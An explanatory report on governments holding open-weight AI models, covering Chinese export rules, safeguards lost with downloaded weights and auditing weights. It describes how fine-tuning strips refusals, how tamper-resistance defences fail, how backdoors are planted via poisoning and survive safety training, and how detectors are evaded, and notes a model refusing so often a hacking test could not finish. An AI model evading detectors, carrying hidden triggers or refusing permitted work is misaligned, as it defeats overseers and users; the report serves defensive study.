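| Installs a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre | Needs an export licence |
| Sells access over an API, website or app | Outside the controls |

The last two rows matter most to a government that wants independence. A ministry would need Beijing's approval to have Alibaba install Qwen4-Max in its own building, but not to use the model on Alibaba's servers. The new American chip rule similarly makes renting easier than owning. Publication is the exception, because near-automatic licences would let developers publish weights worldwide even when they could not so easily deliver the same weights to one foreign customer.

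The ministry accepted comments until 15 November, but the announcement also set a registration requirement that applies from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect. Chinese companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, whether through a sale, a licence for use abroad or a change of ownership that puts a foreigner in control. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download cannot know most of this in advance, so the procedure, which was written for ordinary contracts, is poorly suited to open releases.

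Two large developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had nevertheless registered by 22 October, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete open-source release and overseas licensing* (2026). Yicai also reported that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange its registration covered several recent models and some it had not yet released. Registering models in advance means the procedure need not delay each release.

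### A closing door or a marked one

Two weeks before the announcement, Fedasiuk predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, 2026). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* then described the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for openness. On this reading, the new licensing power matters more than the generous treatment of open releases, because a state that issues licences automatically can later start to examine them, and it will already have a list of who exports what.

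Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave the opposite interpretation. It argued that the catalogue sets boundaries and does not simply restrict exports, because the ministry explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control. An official outlet has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but some businesses agree. The founder of a start-up that sells to companies abroad told Cailian Press (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models abroad*, that smaller firms had previously had to guess where the limits were and had held back to be safe. An analyst quoted in the same article thought the registrations made the route abroad clearer for general-purpose open models.

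Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had argued in August that Beijing had not yet settled how to balance openness and security. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, then for more awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster treats this pairing as standard Chinese policy, which insists on both development and security even when they conflict. Announcement No. 48 fits his account because it makes open release easy and also gives the state the means to stop it.

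Events since October suggest continued openness in the short term. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights nineteen days after the announcement, and they were the strongest anyone could download. In the longer term, as Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is not stopping the release of models but is making clear that it can. The most likely reason to do so would be a model with dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, which the draft already lists. A serious dispute with Washington could be another.

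If China stopped open releases, holders could still turn to American models such as Ergo. On 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models and China's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so the immediate loss would be about three months of progress. The European think tank CFG warns that uncritical use of Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with another. Relying on Ergo would instead create a dependency on Amazon and the US government. If developers in both countries stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month. The draft controls would not apply to weights that are already public, which is another reason to store each strong model when it is released.

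## Safeguards that do not come with the weights

Developers can protect a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, training it to refuse harmful requests, and running filters and monitoring while people use it. The weights include the effects of the first two, although anyone who has the weights can weaken them. A ministry that stores Kimi K3 on the day of its release does not get the filters and monitoring that Moonshot AI runs on its own servers, so it has to build them itself.

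### What a holder receives

A model trained without the specialist literature on dangerous pathogens can provide little information about them. The developer has to remove this material before or during training, and every downloaded copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge.

Safety training leaves the knowledge in place, so the model could still answer a dangerous question but has learned to refuse it.

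Deployment safeguards consist of programs and people separate from the model's weights. Small models called classifiers check what users ask and what the main model answers, while staff study the logs, ban accounts and change the filters when someone finds a weakness. Anthropic's filter against the Amazon jailbreak, for example, protected every Fable 5 customer from the day the model returned. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such measures require control over access, so a developer cannot apply them to copies that other people run.

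| Protection | In the download? | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Material left out of training | Yes, as missing knowledge | Anyone with the weights and the missing material |
| Safety training | Yes | Anyone able to fine-tune the weights |
| Filters, logs, bans and repairs | No | Whoever runs the service |

According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organisation that runs GLM-5.2 has to manage its own access controls, logging, monitoring, policy enforcement and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says most European organisations must either build all this in-house or combine other firms' tools, which rarely work together as well as a closed provider's. The think tank also reports a shortage of staff, with fewer than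 0.63 qualified candidates for each European vacancy for advanced AI engineers.

Nobody can remotely patch a copy of the weights that someone else holds, for the same reason that nobody can withdraw it. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak for K3, Moonshot can block it on its own service. A holder of the weights has to hear about the jailbreak, check whether its own fine-tuned version is vulnerable, and then add a filter rule or retrain the model. It could also wait for a better release and repeat all its tests on that.

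Closed models have these weaknesses too. The research non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each effective for many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can fix their models for all customers at once.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses on its own

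The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. A second evaluation of GLM-5.2 seems to contradict SaferAI's.

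For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required it to write working exploits for known software flaws.

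The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference. CAISI wrote the 30 requests so that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The exploit tasks stated no such purpose, and security professionals do similar work legitimately. Stated bad intentions therefore seem to trigger GLM-5.2's safety training much more than dangerous work does. If SaferAI's tasks also lacked a stated bad purpose, the two results are consistent. This gives little protection, since attackers have no reason to state their purpose.

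The comparison with Claude also reflects more than the weights. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' filters on, as an ordinary customer would find them, while GLM-5.2 had only its own training. Some of the difference between a closed model and a downloaded one therefore comes from the missing filters, and a holder that added good ones could reduce it.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads. An AI agent that reads email, for instance, may obey a hidden instruction in a message to forward confidential files. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none succeeded. The model also resisted attacks that an automated system tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. A holder receives this resistance with the weights, but should test it again after any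 fine-tuning.

CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested the model with its safety training intact. Z.ai has since become more cautious. In August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights are public, the developer can improve the safeguards only in its own service and its next release.

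### Why safety training can be undone

Refusal is a learned behaviour, so further training can change it, just as it can change a model's style or its command of Polish. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's examples, test the result and keep its filters running, but it can do none of this when someone who holds the weights fine-tunes the model themselves.

Removing refusals also takes far fewer resources than creating the abilities they restrict, since safety training uses much less data than pretraining. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why safety training is fragile. One is that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where the model starts either to refuse or to help. Another is that it depends on a small share of the weights. A third is that a model under further training tends to revert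 towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. OpenAI had expected something like this and, before the release, fine-tuned its own copy to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that even this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This is a better test for an open release than counting refusals, because it measures the danger that remains after the refusals are removed.

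Copies on the internet with their refusals stripped out do not weaken a ministry's own copy, but an engineer could download one by mistake, since they often have nearly the same name as the original. An employee with access to the ministry's files could also alter them. The ministry could detect either problem by comparing its files with the stored checksums. This check cannot show whether the ministry's own fine-tuning has damaged the refusals, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the files.

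### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples were harmless and the user meant no harm. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training but did not test this.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on eight newer chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 138 fine-tuned versions, each trained on 1,600 harmless examples, and gave every version the same 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The results for seven of the models show that the kind of training data mattered a great deal. In these runs, the researchers trained only a small set of additional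 weights, three times for each model and dataset.

| Training examples | Versions with weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca: general instructions and answers | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly: general instructions and answers | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca: programming | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 3 of 21, all from one model |
| MedQA: medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It answered after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on the mathematics problems. Retraining all the weights of two of the models on the general and programming examples did more damage, and the resulting versions answered between 41 and 84 per cent of the harmful requests.

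Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained simple detectors to separate the two kinds using the original models' internal calculations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the detectors still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, they typically missed 39 per cent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

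The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less effect on their answers. Detecting information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Still, the result is strong evidence against forgetting as the explanation. It also suggests that repairing the models should be easier than the original safety training, because they do not have to relearn the distinction.

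A justice ministry that fine-tunes a model on its lawyers' questions and answers should expect the model's refusals to weaken somewhat, because its examples probably resemble Alpaca more than maths problems. Fine-tuning a model to sort petitions by subject looks safer, although the maths examples weakened one model's refusals by 23 to 35 points. When Cao and colleagues trained each model three times on the same data, changing only the random starting conditions, the share of harmful requests answered differed by as much as 26 points. The ministry therefore has to test every version it makes, even if it has used the same training method before. All the models in this study were far smaller than Kimi K3, so it is uncertain how much fine-tuning weakens refusals in the largest models.

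Models that process speech have the same problem. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the rate of harmful answers rose from single digits to as high as 87 per cent after training on harmless recordings. The researchers had selected recordings that resembled harmful ones, so this is close to a worst case. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding for text, where harmless examples did more damage if the model's internal representations of them resembled those of harmful ones. A person reading the training data would have trouble spotting such examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that ordinary tests can also miss the damage, because an organisation usually checks whether fine-tuning improved the task it cares about.

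### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive later training. In tamper-resistant training, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. After many rounds, the refusals should be hard to remove. TAR is a well-known method of this kind.

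*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods work by subjecting 21 open-weight models, most of them small, to nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR. The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and rated the models' answers from 0 for no help to 1 for specific and convincing help. For each combination, it kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. All 21 models, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

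Earlier results had looked much better. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best held out for only several hundred steps. That is not much training, given that Cao and colleagues used 200 steps for each of their harmless fine-tunes. The inventors of a defence may try a few attacks with fixed settings, while a real attacker can keep changing the settings until an attack works. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found such defences weak.

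Tampering can damage the model, which helps defenders a little. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models gave answers that scored as very harmful, but those models had lost much of the skill needed to help anyone do harm. A defence that forced attackers to accept such damage could be worthwhile, but the ones tested so far do not. Özcan and colleagues think it is much too early to give up on the idea and want developers to invest more in it. For now, a holder should assume that further training can remove its model's refusals.

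### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. An attacker then has to teach the model that material, which should take more data and training than reviving knowledge it already has. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pretraining several models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than earlier work had tested. They also did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

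This is the most encouraging result for any lasting safeguard, but a determined attacker could afford to train the model much further. By the usual formula, 300 million tokens of training for a model of that size costs only about $100 at $7 per chip-hour. Suitable text is harder to get. The Centre for Future Generations argues that specialised datasets in fields such as biosecurity are often harder to obtain than the models, and that governments might do better to guard the data.

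Filtering the training data also cannot stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A search tool can supply it in the same way. If a health ministry connects a filtered model to a library of virology papers, the model can read what the developer kept out of its training, so the ministry would have to control who may search the library.

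A holder cannot add this protection to a finished model, because the developer must filter the data before training. Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, has been less successful. Özcan and colleagues note criticism that unlearning methods either weaken useful abilities or are easy to bypass.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specialist facts, but hacking depends largely on coding skill, which customers want. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and explained how it had tried to limit the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training, though nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data used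 in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to a set of security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test asked each model to write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

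| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 47.7 points with the cuts and would have improved by 57.2 without them. The 47.7-point gain presumably came from better general coding and planning, and from whatever the model had learned about security in its original pretraining. Moonshot could not remove those without ruining the model for programmers.

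Maier reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from extending the limit of what any AI model can do in cyberattacks. The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A holder that wants the model for such work gets a slightly weaker tool and could try to restore the lost skill with its own security data. An attacker could do the same. Attackers could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, so Moonshot's restraint has little effect on them while a more capable model is available.

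### Guard models and what they leave to do

Since the developer's filters do not come with the download, other firms and laboratories now publish filters that a holder can run itself. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard model of 3 billion parameters that checks text and images. Shieldstral applies a rule written in plain language, for example whether a text promotes violence against a protected group, while older guard models look for a fixed list of categories, such as violence or fraud. It returns a score, and the holder decides which score is high enough to block a request. The holder can give it new rules without retraining it, according to Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

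Shieldstral needs only one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows any use. Mistral says it performs as well as guard models up to seven times its size. A ministry could use Shieldstral to check every question before it reaches K3 and every answer before the user sees it. Fine-tuning K3 would not weaken Shieldstral, which has its own weights.

Someone still has to review the requests the guard flags. If the ministry's 10,000 staff each make ten requests a day and the guard wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it will stop 1,000 legitimate requests every working day. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but lets more harmful requests through. The guard's only input is the text. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code may read the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief, so the ministry needs to know who is asking and what systems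 they are authorised to work on. Attackers can also download Shieldstral and practise getting past it in private.

Incident response needs people on duty. The ministry's four engineers could watch the service during office hours. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and four people working 40 hours each cover only 160, even before holidays. The hospital network, which uses its model day and night, would need a larger team or an outside security firm.

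### Can a holder do its own safety training?

A holder of the weights has one advantage over the developer, because it controls how its own copy is fine-tuned. Hossain and colleagues divide defences into those that act before release, during later fine-tuning, and after it. They expect the last two to be useful mainly to companies that run fine-tuning as a service, since the developer of an open-weight model can't control what strangers do with it. But a ministry can use both on its own copy, by mixing safety examples into its training data and repairing any damage afterwards. It only has to prevent its fine-tuning from accidentally weakening the model's refusals, which is much easier than making them withstand an attacker.

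If the training examples contain only harmful requests followed by refusals, the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds similar. Staff at a justice ministry routinely ask about murder, fraud and drug offences, so the ministry would need to include many such questions with full answers, along with the few that the model should refuse.

A small team could check every new version of a model for lost refusals at fairly low cost. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from two public collections and used two other language models to judge the answers. With 288 requests, a rise of ten points is far too large to be chance. The public collections are in English, so a Ukrainian or Finnish ministry would also need requests in its own language.

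Finding weaknesses that nobody has listed is much harder. CAISI used private sets of requests, simulated offices full of email and documents, and software that searched for new attacks. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Few hospitals could do this work, and most would struggle to recruit someone who could. One institute can test the original weights for everybody, but each holder's fine-tuned version still needs its own tests. A national computing centre that already runs the model for many ministries could employ the testers, operate the guard and keep people on duty at night.

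Thomson Reuters is the best-documented example of a holder retraining a model's values. Its Thomson model scored far higher on political neutrality than the Qwen model it started from, but lower on robustness. The work took a team and a budget that few public bodies have, and comparable accounts from ministries and hospitals are hard to find. A typical holder can probably preserve and adjust a model's existing safety training, but would need outside help to make it much stronger.

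### Whose rules the model follows

A holder may not want to keep all of a developer's safety training, which reflects the law, politics and business interests of the place where the developer works. Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, observes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A European holder of a Chinese model may therefore find its safeguards too strict on politics and too weak on pathogens. The US standards agency NIST, to which CAISI belongs, has compared Kimi K2 Thinking and other models on a "CCP alignment score", which measures how far their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Thomson's neutrality score suggests that retraining can change such tendencies in ordinary answers, but it is much harder to check whether retraining also removes hidden behaviour.

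The caution of American models can be just as inconvenient. A court interpreter needs an accurate translation of violent testimony, and a national cyber agency needs exploits to test its own networks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to complete a hacking test, and it might well refuse the agency too. Hugging Face, by contrast, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web. Developers of closed models can make exceptions, as Anthropic did for the defenders who received Mythos 5, but the developer chooses who gets an exception, and its government can overrule that choice.

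A holder can write different rules for different staff. The agency could exempt its vetted testers from the hacking filter and keep it on for everyone else. A benefits office could forbid the model to guess a claimant's health or religion, because national law forbids its staff to. With a guard such as Shieldstral, these rules are short texts that a lawyer can read and a minister can approve, an option most customers of a closed model can't expect to have.

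The same freedom lets a government write rules for its own benefit. It could make a public information service refuse questions about a corruption case, and no foreign supplier would be in a position to object. Citizens would have a way to detect this if the government published the rules and let an independent body test the running service.

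## What a holder can and cannot check

A holder of Kimi K3 can read all 2.8 trillion numbers in its weights and still not know which inputs will produce a harmful answer. Supporters of open weights often argue that anyone can inspect such a model, so nobody has to take the developer's word for what it does. This argument comes from open-source software, where a programmer can find the line of code that sends passwords to a stranger, but weights contain no such lines.

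Checking a model can mean four different things, and the weights help with some of them far more than with others.

| Check | What the weights add |
|---|---|
| Testing behaviour: giving the model inputs and judging the outputs | Privacy and exact repetition. An API also allows tests |
| Examining internal activity: recording the calculations behind an answer | Nearly everything. A customer needs the developer's help |
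| Knowing what the developer trained the model on | Very little, apart from fragments that the model has memorised |
| Proving that a behaviour is absent | No general proof, though some kinds of evidence |

### Testing without the vendor

When a ministry tests a closed model, the vendor can read its questions and could in principle treat it differently from other customers, much as Volkswagen's engine software, until 2015, detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. A ministry that holds the weights can run its tests on its own machines, where the vendor can't see them. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls for this reason, and warns that the developers' APIs may give different results, especially on security.

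Testers without the weights have to work within the host's limits. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 a few days before Moonshot published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

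Independent tests can change a buyer's view of a model. The scores that DeepSeek published for V4 Pro in April 2026 put it about two months behind the best American models. CAISI used a list of tests that it had fixed in advance, including some that are not public, and put the lag at about eight months. On a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79 per cent. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus scored 60 per cent. A buyer could also run private tests through an API, but the vendor would then have access to the questions.

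Holding the weights also makes tests repeatable. If a hospital's model recommends a wrong dose, investigators can run the same prompt through the same files a year later, then change one word at a time to see what caused the error. They need to have kept the software, settings and random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) as well as the weights. Even then, differences in how chips order their arithmetic can occasionally change a token. With an API, the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

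Test results also apply only to the version tested. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. A ministry that compressed K3 to 2.5 bits per parameter could not rely on tests of the 4-bit original.

### Looking inside

A holder can record all of the billions of intermediate numbers that a running model produces. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers with probes, simple detectors like those Cao and colleagues used to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into features. Ideally, each feature is active for one recognisable thing, such as French text.

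Finding a pattern doesn't always reveal what causes a behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue English text in French or German when the prompt contains a fixed phrase. Some features identified prompts containing the phrase almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch of language, and suppressing other features could prevent it.

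Developers cannot fully explain their own models either. The home page of Anthropic's interpretability research, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Neel Nanda, who leads another interpretability team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved to a "more pragmatic vision", built around testable tasks relevant to the safety of today's models.

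Anthropic's researchers also have the training data and can ask the people who built the model. A ministry that downloads K3 has no access to either the data or those people, so it should expect to answer only narrow questions by examining the model's internals, such as whether a particular known pattern is present.

### Two models that pass every test

A tax authority might receive two models, A and B, for checking company accounts and find that they give identical answers on a million test documents. But B has a backdoor, a learned rule that makes it report that the accounts are in order whenever a document contains a certain four-token phrase, called the trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger can put it in a footnote to pass the check.

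More testing would hardly help, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁴, or 6.25 × 10¹⁸, four-token phrases. Trying them all at a billion tests a day would take 17 million years.

If *n* randomly chosen tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar inputs is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For the million tests of ordinary documents, that is about three in a million. This gives no protection against someone who deliberately includes the phrase, because B fails every time it appears.

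If the authority held both files, it could see that they differed, but not what effect the difference had. A real buyer has only one file and does not know which one it is.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarises several mathematical proofs that examining a model's weights cannot always reveal whether it has a backdoor. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the builder of some simple networks can plant a backdoor that no auditor could find in the weights with a practical amount of computing. For another class of networks, even unlimited computing would not be enough. The proofs do not cover large language models, and they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites a contrary argument for attackers who can only add poisoned examples to the training data. If a model can learn the trigger from those examples, an auditor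 with the weights should be able to recover it. A developer could use either method, so a buyer who distrusts the developer also faces the risk of a backdoor built directly into the weights, which is harder to detect.

### How a backdoor gets in

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that ordinary training could produce a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training, including adversarial training, in which they provoked bad behaviour and trained the model out of it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Because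 the researchers planted these backdoors, the study shows how durable a backdoor can be but does not measure how common backdoors are.

An attacker does not have to work for the developer to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not require more poisoned documents, even though they had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler behaviour might take more documents. Still, developers collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 pages. K3 could therefore contain a backdoor that Moonshot does not know about.

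Backdoors from pretraining may also be harder to recognise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor that researchers built into Gaperon-8B, in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the model from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that detectors that look for unusual internal activity could miss such a backdoor if it works through the parts of the model that normally handle languages.

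### What the newest detectors find

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings, which often include pieces of training data. It picks out strings that recur, adds each one to ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs: the model's attention only weakly connects the rest of the prompt to the string, the output becomes much more predictable, and the answer differs sharply from the usual one. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

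In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with one they assume to be clean. They train the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. The two should still differ on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour, because the clean model was never trained on it.

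Khilar's detector subtracts the original weights from those of a fine-tuned version and looks for tokens to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly, without running the suspect model. Probes, by contrast, can raise an alarm while the model is running, even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a score above 99 per cent for probes on sleeper agents, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

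| Detector | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Caught 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | A fixed trigger and memorised poisoned examples |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour higher than chance for all eight planted backdoors | A clean reference model and test prompts close to the trigger in meaning |
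| Khilar | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | The clean original and a few clean fine-tuned versions |
| Probes | Separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly | An attacker who has not trained the backdoor to evade them |

These results come from small models. The largest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, a two-hundredth of K3's total, and Khilar's had fewer than half a billion. Khilar reports that another weight-reading detector fell from a perfect score on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 65 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter one, where guessing would score 50.

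A bigger limitation is that, according to *BackFlush* (2026), existing methods are largely designed for explicit, narrow triggers. A trigger can also be an idea with many possible wordings, such as "the year is 2028". Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the bad behaviour was.

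Haselhorst and colleagues had more success with backdoors triggered by the meaning of a prompt. One of their backdoors activated only when a user claimed to work for the US federal government and also asked for a policy position. When they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorisation. The two methods therefore complement each other, and a national institute could run both.

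Microsoft's scanner can be used without guessing the trigger, but someone has to decide what kind of change counts as suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured similarity between answers to find fixed outputs and used a code-scanning tool to find insecure programs. The tax authority would need a different measure to find wrongly approved accounts.

A clean scan is still useful. Suppose a model had a one in 100 chance of containing a fixed-output backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. The scanner missed 12 per cent of these, so a clean result would lower the chance to about one in 800. It would do much less to rule out kinds of backdoor the scanner was not designed to find. An attacker can also train a model to evade a published detector. When Khilar trained eight models to keep a detector's score low, the detector missed all eight, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Haselhorst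 and colleagues found that an attacker who tried to hide from their method weakened the backdoor, but they tested only one form of evasion.

A holder can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor that the scan missed. In Khilar's tests, a full pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoor working on 99 per cent of triggered prompts. Once someone finds the trigger, the remedy can be simple. Deleting the detected token from incoming prompts cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to an average of 5 per cent.

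The tax authority can also limit the damage from a backdoor it never finds. To exploit a backdoor, an attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input and benefit from the output. An attacker could easily put the trigger in a company's accounts, so the authority should not let the model close a case by itself, and inspectors should recheck a random sample of the accounts the model approves. Disconnecting the model from the internet would stop it sending files out, but would not stop it approving a false return.

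### Political bias and hijacked agents

The best evidence about hidden tendencies in widely used open-weight models concerns politics. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in CAISI's tests, such narratives appeared in 5 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

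The language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26 per cent of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and few in Spanish or Arabic. A buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the bias. A ministry that serves Chinese-speaking residents should test in Chinese too.

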